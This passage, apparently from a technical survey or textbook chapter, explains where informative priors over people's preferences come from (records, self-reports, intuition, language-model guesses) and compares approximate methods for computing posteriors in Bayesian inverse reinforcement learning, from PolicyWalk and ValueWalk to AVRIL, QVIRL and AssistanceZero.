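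Suppose a company will sell a second version of its product without the feature if at least 20 percent of people prefer it that way. At the true variance of 0.25, the company would sell one version. Under the default prior, the estimated variance is 0.43 and the estimated share is 21 percent, so the company would sell two. The two fits predict the same 62 percent of choices for the feature and give nearly the same weights for each respondent, so an analyst who compared only the predictions and weights would have missed the difference. With 1,000 respondents, the estimated share under the default prior would be 18 percent, and the company would sell one version under either prior.

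## Where informative priors come from

In a choice survey, researchers can use the answers of a few hundred other respondents to estimate what any one respondent is likely to want. An adviser who meets a single new person has no such group and needs a prior from elsewhere. It can come from records of earlier people, the person's own statements, or a language model. How the adviser can use the prior depends partly on what it is supposed to describe.

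### One person or many

Suppose half of all travellers value an hour of travel time saved at 10 euros and the other half at 30. A railway planning a faster line can use this distribution to describe its passengers, while someone advising a single traveller can use it as a prior belief that either value is equally likely. After enough of the traveller's choices, the adviser's distribution will settle on one value. The railway's will stay just as wide because its passengers really do differ.

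Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, argue that a group has no utility function of its own, and that the proper aim is to estimate how utility functions are distributed across its members. Their reason is that, in the standard theory of rational choice, observations can bring two people's probabilities closer together, but nothing similar makes their utilities converge.

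Their method starts with a large number of imaginary people, whose utilities are drawn from a deliberately vague distribution. A program works out what each of them would choose, then adjusts their weights until their combined choices match those of the real group. In a small illustration with ten imaginary people, two pick the first option from a menu, three the second and five the third, while the real shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The program raises the weight of each person who picked the first option from 0.1 to 0.25 and lowers the weight of each who picked the third from 0.1 to 0.04. It then does the same for a second menu, which disturbs the match on the first, so it alternates between the two menus until both match.

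The starting distribution acts as a prior here. Four of the ten imaginary people make the same choice from both menus, so they end with equal weights, although one values the first option at 0.60 and another at 0.12. The real choices cannot distinguish between these four, so their relative weights do not change. In the same way, the prior determines the inferred utilities along any direction that the data leave undetermined.

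Neslo and Cooke tried the method on 19 people who ranked 17 states of health in overlapping groups of five. Thirteen ranked every state consistently, and a model with six weights, for things like pain and mobility, fitted their rankings well. But when Neslo and Cooke fitted the model only to the ranks that more than 30 percent of people had given a state, it predicted the less popular ranks badly, except on average. This was a hard test, because each of those less popular ranks came from at most three of the 13 people.

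Their argument against a single utility function for a group is convincing, but it still allows an adviser to treat a distribution over utilities as a belief about one person. Chajewska and colleagues describe their distribution as a belief about one patient, and estimate it from earlier patients. Estimating it this way is sound if the adviser knows nothing relevant that sets the new patient apart. An adviser who knows that a traveller is on business, for example, should start from the distribution for business travellers.

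The two readings also differ in what an average means. Averaging over a belief about one person gives that person's expected utility, while averaging over a population combines the utilities of different people, which requires a common scale. Neslo and Cooke assume such a scale, based on two outcomes that everybody ranks the same way, but people's choices cannot confirm this assumption.

### Records of earlier people

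An analyst can build a prior from records by collecting earlier people's choices or stated utilities, fitting a population distribution to them, and treating the new person as a draw from that distribution. This helps most people but can badly mislead the adviser about a few.

Suppose travellers value an hour at 15 euros on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the new traveller's choices suggest 40 with a standard error of 10. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate weights each number by one over its variance:

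$$\frac{15/5^2+40/10^2}{1/5^2+1/10^2}=20$$

The posterior has a standard deviation of 4.5 euros, so the analyst would assign a probability of about four in a million to a value of 40 euros or more. With 25 times as many choices, the standard error falls to 2 euros and the estimate rises to about 37 euros.

Whether the first estimate is a mistake depends on the traveller. If the population is normal, most people whose first few choices suggest 40 euros gave that impression by chance, and their true values average 20. For a traveller at exactly the population average, the prior reduces the typical error from 10 euros to 2. For a traveller whose true value is 40, it increases the typical error from 10 euros to 20. The prior reduces the typical error for everyone within about 12 euros of the average, which is nearly 99 percent of this population. An analyst who checks only the average error will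 therefore see a clear improvement and may never notice that the estimates are worse for travellers far from the average.

The normal curve makes estimates worse for unusual people. It implies that only one traveller in 3.5 million values an hour at 40 euros or more, which is not credible. If the analyst instead assumes that one traveller in 20 belongs to a second group, with a mean of 40 euros and a standard deviation of 10, the same few choices give an estimate of 27 euros instead of 20, and the longer record gives 40. The mixture of Gaussians that Chajewska and Koller used can represent this second group, but the data must include enough unusual people to identify it.

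Records also reflect the biases of whoever collected them. The 51 women in the prenatal database were all considering prenatal diagnosis, so women who would never have considered it are missing. The sample was too small to show how utilities change with age, and Chajewska and colleagues used the same distribution for women of 20 and 45. They also mention that practitioners have observed that women who know a child with Down's syndrome tend to rate outcomes involving the syndrome lower. If a database does not record whether a woman knows such a child, women who do and women who don't would be given the same prior.

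Data from a population can show which preferences go together, as well as their average and spread. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these patterns to tailor an AI assistant's answers to new users. Its program, CAPE, learns from earlier users' complete profiles, which record how much each user wants things like a conversational tone or formal definitions. It then asks a new user five questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, and predicts the rest of the profile. In one example, after a user expresses a strong dislike of a conversational tone, CAPE asks about formal definitions, which the user turns out to want.

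Bose and colleagues scored the tailored answers on a scale where 0 is an answer written without knowing the user and 100 is one written from the user's true profile. Across four kinds of problem, CAPE scored between 77 and 87 after asking five questions. Giving everyone an answer suited to the average user scored between 72 and 82, so the questions added only four to six points. When the researchers removed the correlations between preferences, further questions hardly improved on the answer for the average user. Most of the gain therefore came from inferring preferences that CAPE had not asked about.

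All the users were simulated. CAPE needs to learn from complete profiles, which are much harder to get from real people. Bose and colleagues warn that the correlations may include social biases, and recommend letting users correct what the system infers about them.

### What people say about themselves

A person's own statements avoid the problem of the unusual traveller because they describe that person rather than the population. The simplest way to use a statement is to centre the prior on the stated value and set its width to the typical error of such statements. If the traveller with a true value of 40 euros says "about 35", and such answers are typically off by 10, a prior with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 10 starts closer to the true value than the population prior does.

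Stated values depend on how the interviewer asks for them. In a standard gamble, the interviewer can lower the probability of the good outcome in small steps, alternate between high and low values, or keep halving the range. Chajewska and colleagues cite research showing that the final utility depends on the method used. They add that people need training before they can answer such questions, and that many still contradict themselves afterwards. Asking more questions will not average out an error shared by all of a person's answers.

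Correcting someone else's guess may be easier than producing a number. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people made 20 choices, either between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. After each choice, a program displayed three statements about what the choice seemed to reveal, such as that the person loves emotionally deep films. Some participants could keep or delete each statement, while others could change it to any of five levels, from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

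The program averaged these responses into a stated profile $\bar w$, with one weight for each of ten dimensions such as humour or suspense. It then chose the weights $w$ that minimised

$$-\log P(c\mid w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert w-\bar w\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the person's choices. The two penalties together amount to a Gaussian prior with mean $\kappa\bar w/(\lambda+\kappa)$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\lambda+\kappa}$ for each weight. κ therefore sets how much the model trusts what people say about themselves, and the result is a MAP estimate.

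Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how well this predicted choices left out of the fit, compared with the same model without the statements. They tuned κ and λ on other participants first:

| | Change from keeping or deleting statements | Change from choosing a level |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas (450 people in the study) | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films (449 people in the study) | −0.7 points | +2.6 points |

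The drop for films could be due to chance. The statements helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and they helped less as more choices were added.

The gains may be modest partly because $\bar w$ is not a true prior. When a participant kept a statement, the average used the value the program had inferred from that same choice. A participant who kept every statement therefore added no information, and the model counted their choices twice. Letting people choose a level gives them more chance to add information, although the program still suggests an answer first.

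Participants also preferred the summaries based on their statements in every version of the study, including the film version, where the statements had not improved prediction. When people agree with a description of their tastes, they show that it sounds right to them, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

### What people assume about each other

An analyst with no records and no statements may fall back on intuition. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, measured what intuition assumes by asking 73 students to play repeated games. In each game, one student chose between two ways of paying themselves and a partner, and the partner predicted the choice. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much weight students gave to each motive. From the predictions, they estimated the weights that students expected in others before seeing any choices:

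| Motive | Average weight in choices | Average weight expected in others |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Partner's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Students correctly expected others to care more about their own payoff than their partner's, but they underestimated the difference. On average, people gave their partner's payoff 7 percent of the weight they gave their own, while students expected 33 percent. Students also expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, when the opposite was true. Economists' standard model of fairness also assumes that people mind being behind more, so experts might have made the same mistake.

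These estimates are less certain than two decimal places suggest. In simulations with known weights, the researchers' estimates of individuals' dislike of being ahead correlated at only 0.60 with the true values, although the estimated population average showed little bias. The students also knew they might meet the same partner again, which may have made them more generous than they would be with a stranger.

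People do revise these beliefs. In another experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four computer players with fixed motives. A Bayesian model that estimated each person's starting prior and updated it after every observed choice fitted their predictions far better than a model with a fixed prior or one that used only the last choice. An analyst's intuitive prior is probably wrong in places too, and how long those errors matter depends on how readily the prior can change.

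### Asking a language model

Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about what people buy and why, so they can guess at preferences when nobody has run a survey. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, turned such guesses into priors for the logit model. They asked for amounts of money, because logit coefficients have no natural unit and would be awkward to ask for directly. For example, they asked how much a particular Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour, or to take the train if every option took the same time and cost the same.

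If the language model answers $v$ francs an hour, the coefficients are

$$\beta_{\text{cost}}=-k,\qquad \beta_{\text{time}}=-k\,\frac{v}{60}$$

where time is in minutes and $k$ is the utility of one franc. An answer of 30 francs an hour makes a minute worth half a franc. The researchers then multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its attribute across the survey's options, and divide by the standard deviation of cost. If travel times vary by 60 minutes and costs by 50 francs, the coefficients become $-k$ for cost and $-0.6k$ for time. For credit cards, whose fees and rates were disguised in the data, the language model rated each feature from −100 to 100 instead.

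The researchers set $k$ to 1, so if one of two otherwise equal options is cheaper by one standard deviation, the person takes it 73 percent of the time. $k$ serves as α, the choice sensitivity, and can't be derived from statements about willingness to pay. The prior is a normal distribution centred on the converted coefficients, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, which leaves a 16 percent chance that the person prefers higher prices.

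Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, using 100 people from each and a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B. The London data record real trips, and the other six come from surveys about hypothetical choices. The language model received a short profile of each person, such as their age, income and reason for travelling. The comparison prior had the same width but was centred on zero. The table also includes a hierarchical model fitted to everyone else in the survey, and the number of surveyed people that model needed before it predicted as well as the language model's prior:

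| Choices | Correct with zero-centred prior | Correct with language-model prior | Correct with full-survey prior | Worth in surveyed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 63% | 70% | 10 |
| London trips | 22% | 62% | 78% | 18 |
| Cars in the United States | 34% | 52% | 64% | 7 |
| Cars in China | 36% | 44% | 50% | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car | 49% | 54% | 66% | 18 |
| Beer | 35% | 48% | 54% | 38 |
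| Credit cards | 51% | 63% | 75% | 12 |

The model made these predictions before it had data on any of the person's choices. The gains over the zero-centred prior range from 5 to 40 percentage points, but the largest overstate the improvement because the zero-centred prior did worse than random picking on the Swiss and London trips. Random picking would have been right 35 percent of the time on the Swiss trip and 25 percent on the London trip, and the gains over it are about 27 and 37 points.

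The last column uses log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the option each person chose. It penalises confident mistakes heavily. By this measure, the language model's guess does about as well as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. Counting only correct predictions, it does about as well as a survey of six people at most, except for beer, where it matches a survey of about 65. For Chinese car buyers, its log-loss was slightly worse than that of the zero-centred prior, and it beat only surveys so small that their priors were badly overconfident. A company that can survey 50 customers should probably do so, and a language model is most useful before that survey.

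Arcanjo and colleagues conclude that on most of the datasets, the language model helped mainly through its general knowledge of the kind of choice, rather than through information about the individual. The personal profile raised accuracy from 47 to 62 percent for London trips, but lowered it by three points for credit cards, where the profile contained only age, sex and income. The language model may have been applying stereotypes about who wants which card. All seven datasets are public, so its training data may also have included material about some of them, in which case it would do worse on a new product.

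The choice of language model can matter too. The older model Gemma-3-12B gave implausibly large amounts of money, and its priors for Swiss travel and American cars had a worse log-loss than an uninformed baseline. Its successor did not have this problem.

A language model can also shape a prior by suggesting what people might care about. In the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a language model produced the ten dimensions by listing reasons for choosing each option and grouping them into themes. Restricting the preference model to these dimensions improved its predictions by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random directions. These gains were larger than those from people's own corrections. For films, however, a standard statistical summary of the options did just as well, so the main benefit there was that people could read the dimensions. Like any restriction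 on the form of the utility function, this one gives no prior probability to tastes that the ten dimensions cannot express.

### Why a narrow prior does lasting harm

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each amount, but the ranges were far too narrow. With the ranges as stated, the log-loss for Swiss travellers was 0.883 before any choices were observed and 0.842 after six. With ranges 16 times as wide, the log-loss started higher, at 0.975, but fell to 0.618 after six choices. Asking the language model eight times and using the spread of its answers also gave ranges that were too narrow, because the answers varied much less than real travellers do.

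A calculation with normal distributions shows why width matters for so long. Suppose the centre of the prior is wrong by $d$, its standard deviation is $s$, and each batch of choices measures the person's value with a standard error of $e$. After $n$ batches, the average estimate is still wrong by

$$\frac{d}{1+n s^2/e^2}$$

The error halves after $e^2/s^2$ batches, however far off the centre was. A prior that is 16 times narrower therefore needs 256 times as many choices to correct the same proportion of its error. Here are the average estimates for a traveller who values an hour at 25 euros, with a standard error of 10 euros per batch:

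| Batches of choices | Prior centred on 20 euros, standard deviation 1 | Prior centred on 5 euros, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 24.8 |

The narrow prior's estimate starts four times closer to the truth than the wide prior's, but is further away by the fourth batch. After ten batches, the narrow prior's posterior has a standard deviation of about 1 euro even though its estimate is off by 4.5 euros, so an analyst would see no reason to collect more choices. The wide prior's posterior has a standard deviation of 3 euros, which is larger than its remaining error of 1.8 euros. A prior that gives some values zero probability is the extreme case of a narrow prior.

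People's own statements can produce the same problem if the model relies on them too heavily. In their experiment, Wojtowicz and colleagues set κ to 2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 for each weight. When they later looked for the κ that best predicted dilemma choices, it was nearly always between 0.01 and 1, or a standard deviation between 1 and about 10.

Widening the prior too far discards information from the source. When Arcanjo and colleagues widened the stated ranges 64-fold, the log-loss after six choices rose again, to 0.724. A narrow prior may be better if an adviser must act before seeing any choices. The original ranges predicted 67 percent of first choices correctly, compared with 55 percent for the ranges widened 16-fold.

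A single width for every coefficient ignores which tastes vary most and which go together, so it is better to estimate the covariance from real people. Arcanjo and colleagues kept the centre of the language model's prior and took the covariance from the full survey. With no choices observed, this changed accuracy by no more than two points on any dataset. After 11 credit-card choices, accuracy was 77.5 percent instead of 70.9, close to the 77.9 percent reached when the centre also came from the survey.

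## Computing the posterior over reward functions

A prior is useful only if the analyst can combine it with the person's choices. This takes one line of arithmetic when there are only two possibilities for how much the person values travel time. In a sequential problem with an unknown reward for every state, the exact calculation is usually infeasible, and the approximation used instead can change the result.

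### Why exact calculation fails

Bayes' theorem divides the prior times the likelihood by the sum of that product over all possible reward functions. If each state can have one of ten rewards, the sum has $10^{16}$ terms for 16 states and $10^{144}$ for 144 states. If rewards can take any real value, the sum becomes an integral with one dimension per state.

Each term in the total is expensive too. The softmax likelihood depends on the long-run values Q*, which satisfy the Bellman equation

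$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b Q^*(s',b)$$

where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$. Q* appears on both sides, so a program has to solve for all states together, which is the agent's own planning problem. In environments that need a neural network to represent Q*, one solution can take hours, as Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, and a sampler may need thousands of them.

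Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which is also used to fit hierarchical models to choice surveys, avoids computing the posterior's normalizing constant. It takes a random walk through the reward functions, comparing two at a time, and needs only the ratio of their posterior densities, in which the constant cancels. Each reward function it considers still requires planning, because each has its own optimal action values, Q*.

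### PolicyWalk, line by line

Ramachandran and Amir designed a sampler called PolicyWalk that plans only when it has to. It moves over a grid of reward functions in which neighbouring points are a small step δ apart:

1. Pick a random reward function $R$ on the grid.
2. Find the best policy π for $R$ by policy iteration, a standard algorithm that keeps switching to better actions until none is left.
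3. Pick one of the neighbours of $R$ at random and call it $\tilde R$.
4. Compute the long-run value of every action under $\tilde R$, assuming that the agent follows π afterwards.
5. If some action now beats the one that π recommends, run policy iteration again, starting from π. Otherwise, keep π.
6. Move to $\tilde R$ if its posterior density is higher than that of $R$. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and otherwise stay at $R$ with the old policy.
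7. Go back to step 3.

After many rounds, the analyst averages the reward functions that the walk has visited. Steps 4 and 5 reduce the computation needed. While the policy stays the same, the values are a linear function of the rewards, so the program can update them with little computation. When the best policy changes, it usually changes only a little, so policy iteration needs just a few rounds to find the new one.

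In the railcard example, the traveller should stay with the bus if an hour is worth less than 12 euros and buy the card if it is worth more. A walk in steps of one euro therefore recomputes the best policy only when it crosses 12 euros. Suppose the analyst has a uniform prior, has seen one purchase and knows that α is 0.2. The purchase has probability 0.574 if an hour is worth 15 euros and 0.550 if it is worth 14, so a walk at 15 euros accepts a proposed move to 14 with probability 0.96.

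Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using the behaviour of two imperfect agents. One had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The rewards PolicyWalk inferred, and the policies based on them, were much closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior itself in a 16-state problem, by comparing a plot of sampled rewards for two states with a plot of the rewards that had actually produced the same behaviour. The plots looked alike, but this is weak evidence for problems with hundreds of states.

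### The polynomial-time guarantee

A random walk must run long enough that its starting point has little effect on its samples. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with $N$ states, PolicyWalk gets within an error $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to $N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The proof assumes a uniform prior and a limit on the size of each reward, $R_{\max}$, that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Their own formulas suggest that this limit does matter, although they write that it is "not really a restriction" because the analyst can multiply the rewards by a constant afterwards without changing the best policy.

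The proof relies on a lemma about random walks on a cube. If the logarithm of the density falls short of being concave by at most $B$, the lemma's bound on the number of steps contains the factor $e^{2B}$. For PolicyWalk, the proof finds that $B$ is $2\alpha N R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The $N$ in this expression stands for the number of observed actions, which the proof takes to be no larger than the number of states. Let

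$$x=\frac{\alpha N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Putting the proof's quantities into the lemma then gives, for rewards of any size, a bound proportional to

$$N^2x^2e^{4x}\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

If $R_{\max}$ is proportional to $1/N$, then $x$ stays constant as the problem grows, and the bound grows only as $N^2$. If $R_{\max}$ is fixed, $N$ is in the exponent.

Rescaling the rewards does not remove it, because choice probabilities depend only on α times the rewards. An analyst who divides the rewards by $N$ therefore has to decide whether to rescale α too.

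Shrinking the rewards without changing α weakens the evidence from the expert's choices. With 100 states, rewards between −1 and 1, α at 1 and γ at 0.9, the long-run values of two actions in the same state can differ by up to 18, so the model allows for an expert who almost never makes a mistake. If the analyst shrinks the rewards to between −0.01 and 0.01, the largest difference is 0.18, and an expert with two options picks the better one at most 54 percent of the time under the model. A hundred such choices can shift the odds between two reward functions no further than one choice could before. Multiplying the average reward function by 100 at the end restores its scale but does not recover the lost evidence.

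Raising α to 100 preserves the influence of the evidence, so the posterior is the original one on a smaller scale. But $x$ also returns to its original value of 1,000, and $e^{4x}$ is about $10^{1737}$. Leaving α at 1 reduces $x$ to 10, but the bound is still around $10^{23}$ steps, which offers little practical reassurance.

Limiting the rewards limits the evidence, because $x$ measures how far all the observed behaviour together can move the log-likelihood. The guarantee covers problems in which this total stays fixed while the number of unknown rewards grows. The proof leaves out the softmax denominators, but restoring them changes only the constant in the exponent. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the time PolicyWalk needs, so it doesn't show that the algorithm is slow. It also doesn't remove the need to check whether a particular walk has converged.

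### Sampling values instead of rewards

Planning is hard in only one direction. Getting from rewards to values means solving the Bellman equation, but getting from values back to rewards takes one subtraction:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b Q^*(s',b)$$

For a traveller who values an hour at 30 euros, buying the railcard has a Q* of 90, and having the card the next day is worth 150. The reward on the day of purchase is therefore 90 − 0.9 × 150, or −45. This matches what happens that day, when the traveller saves 15 euros' worth of time and pays 60 euros for the card.

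*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes a set of Q* values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and derives the rewards only to evaluate their prior density. It needs a correction factor because equal ranges of Q* values do not correspond to equal ranges of rewards. Bajgar and colleagues also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose long moves that the sampler is still likely to accept.

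They timed three samplers on small grids. Successive positions in a random walk resemble each other, so the table shows the seconds each sampler took to produce as much information as one independent draw:

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

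With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand independent draws, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accounts for a factor of 13 in this difference, and working with values accounts for a further factor of 24. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' posteriors on the smallest grid and found that they matched.

ValueWalk loses some of this precision when states are continuous. A neural network then replaces the table of values, and the sampler explores the network's parameters. In tests on three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, ValueWalk also ran without a model of the environment. It evaluated the prior only at states in the demonstrations and used the one observed next state instead of an average over possible next states. These runs took 2 to 19 hours.

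Sampling still takes a lot of computation when the number of reward functions is unknown. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) deals with demonstrations from a mixture of people, so a single reward function would describe none of them. Its sampler groups the demonstrations into as many types as the data support. Planning inside each likelihood evaluation is still the bottleneck, so the sampler runs the work in parallel.

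### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a convenient family of distributions and looks for the member $q$ that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log P(c\mid R)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big)$$

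The first term rewards explaining the choices $c$, and the second penalises moving away from the prior.

Computing the first term would still require solving a planning problem for every reward function that $q$ allows. Chan and van der Schaar avoided this in their 2021 method, AVRIL, by training one network for the values and another that gives each reward a mean and a variance. They added a term, weighted by λ, that keeps the two networks consistent. One training run of a few minutes then replaces thousands of planning problems. But they recognised that a single set of values can't match a whole distribution of reward functions, so AVRIL doesn't measure uncertainty about the values.

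"Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" applies its method, AVRIL, to hospital records to infer the goals behind intensive-care decisions. AVRIL predicted doctors' use of ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods tested, and it inferred a higher reward for ventilating patients whose blood oxygen was low. That is medically sensible, but nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so the posterior can't be checked against it.

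Small grids can. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated 100 grids of 64 states and gave each method five demonstrations of five steps. They used ValueWalk as the reference for a new variational method, QVIRL, and for a version of AVRIL that knew how the grids worked. In the last column, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100:

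| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Score of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

Bajgar and colleagues had an interest in QVIRL's success, but they chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to the reference. In a separate test with nine states, small changes in λ greatly altered AVRIL's posterior. At λ = 0.1 it was nearly the same as the prior, and at λ = 0.5 it had almost no uncertainty about eight of the nine rewards.

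QVIRL puts a normal distribution on the values, including their correlations, and derives the rewards from them by the same subtraction as ValueWalk. This requires two further approximations: QVIRL treats the largest of several normal variables as normal, although it is not, and it approximates the average of the softmax rule over uncertain values.

QVIRL is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw screen images. From 20 demonstrations of each game, it averaged 19.7 points at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a leading method that doesn't compute a posterior, averaged 20.0 and 740. No exact posterior is available for these games, so we can't check whether QVIRL's uncertainty is as accurate there as on the grids. In large environments the user also has to set a weight on the prior term, and doubling that weight has roughly the same effect as discarding half the choices.

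### Learning from examples with known goals

An analyst who has seen other people pursue known goals can avoid planning altogether. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, had in mind doctors whose notes state the aims of treatment. To estimate how likely an action is under a candidate reward function $R$, their program averages over recorded examples, each with a state $s_j$, an action $a_j$ and a known reward function $R_j$:

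$$\hat P(s,a\mid R)=\frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}$$

$K$ and $K'$ are bell-shaped scores that are high when two things are similar. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the set of reward functions that produce the right behaviour as the data grow without limit, provided the examples cover the space of reward functions.

Their experiments were far from that limit. On a grid with 25 unknown rewards, they used examples from three other reward functions. The posterior mean had its highest reward in the correct corner but was wrong in several other states. Mandyam and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of estimating so many rewards with kernels. For larger problems, they described the reward function with two or three weights.

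The formula suggests a more basic limit on what the data can determine about $R$. When $K'$ is a Gaussian function of ordinary distance, as it was here, the squared length of $R$ cancels from the fraction. With examples from $J$ reward functions, the likelihood then depends on $R$ only through $J-1$ weighted sums of its rewards. Three example functions can therefore provide evidence about at most two of the 25 directions in which the grid's rewards can vary, and the prior determines the other 23. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, four example functions could in principle determine all three reward weights. With fewer than 1,000 observed actions in that simulation, KD-BIRL's reward functions led to treatment policies at least as good as AVRIL's.

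*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict the reward function directly from behaviour. It proves that the prediction approaches the best single answer a Bayesian could give for imitating the person, as long as the model is flexible enough and the training data cover the relevant cases. The model outputs one reward function instead of a posterior. The mix of reward functions in the training data acts as the prior, so the model needs more evidence to predict a goal that was rare in training.

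### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of learned inference so far. Their assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. The world has 1,100 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Placing or removing a block earns a point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses one if it moves it further away, so every possible plan is a different reward function. This gives more than $10^{400}$ possible reward functions, while earlier studies of this kind had fewer than 20.

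Laidlaw and colleagues take their prior from a collection of houses that people had built for an earlier project. Their likelihood comes from a model of how people build, which combines planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Exact inference would require computing the probability of the person's actions so far under every possible house. Instead, they simulated many building sessions in which the intended house was known and trained a neural network to predict that house from the actions up to that point. They scored the network by the log probability it gave to the true house. Only the exact posterior would achieve the best possible average score, so training pushes the network towards it.

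The network's probabilities for the plan are the approximate part of the inference. They contain ordinary training error, and they also cannot represent dependence between locations, because the network gives separate probabilities for the ten block types at each location. Suppose a wall of 20 blocks is equally likely to be all wood or all stone. The network can at best give wood and stone a probability of one half each at every location. Multiplying these probabilities gives the all-wood wall a probability of about one in a million, and nearly all the rest goes to walls that mix wood and stone, which nobody would build.

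This restriction does little harm in the game because the points for a block depend only on its own location, so the program can average the points exactly over the network's probabilities. The restriction would matter more if the reward depended on the blocks matching. The program chooses its actions by simulating what it and the person might do next. Once the person places some stone, the network can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

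With a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen real people also needed fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate one. Their houses came from a separate part of the same collection as the training houses, so the prior suited them well. Someone with a more unusual house in mind would probably get less help.

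### How an approximation acts as a prior

Every approximate posterior $q$ is the exact posterior for some other prior. Dividing it by the likelihood gives that prior, up to a constant:

$$\tilde P(R)\propto\frac{q(R)}{P(c\mid R)}$$

The analyst never chose this prior and usually never sees it. It can also depend on the choices themselves, which a genuine prior can't.

Suppose a traveller always takes a fast train that gets them home an hour earlier. They may enjoy the extra hour at home, dislike the extra hour of travel, or both, and the analyst can learn only the sum of the two from their choices. Say the analyst gives the euro value of each a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 euros, and the choices show that the sum is 20 euros, give or take 1. In the exact posterior, each value is about 10 euros with a standard deviation of about 7. If the analyst uses variational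 inference with a separate normal distribution for each value, the estimates are the same but the standard deviations are only about 1 euro. The choices provide no information about the difference between the two values, so the analyst should be as unsure of it as before, but the approximation makes its standard deviation ten times too small.

The approximate posterior would mislead an employer who offers this traveller a hotel room next to the office. The room suits someone who hates the journey but does little for someone who wants to be home, and the approximate posterior gives almost no probability to either possibility.

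A normal distribution that includes correlations, like QVIRL's, would get this example right, but it still can't represent two separate explanations. In a nine-state test of ValueWalk, the expert always walked to a corner where the task ended. The corner might be rewarding, or the expert might be going there to escape unpleasant states. ValueWalk's samples included both possibilities, and the corner's reward was negative only when other rewards were negative too.

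Variational inference tends to keep one such explanation and drop the other. Suppose the exact posterior has two well-separated peaks with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A normal distribution fitted to the larger peak has a KL divergence of 0.51, compared with 0.92 for one fitted to the smaller peak. A normal distribution stretched over both peaks usually has a higher divergence, because it also covers the implausible region between them. An optimiser that starts near the smaller peak can stop there, and the analyst then reports the less likely explanation as nearly certain. If the analyst uses this result as the prior for the next batch of choices, the other explanation starts with almost no probability.

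Running the optimiser from several starting points can reveal a second peak. Bajgar and colleagues also suggest using ValueWalk to find out which family of distributions suits a problem before switching to a faster method.

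## Bayesian reward models for language models

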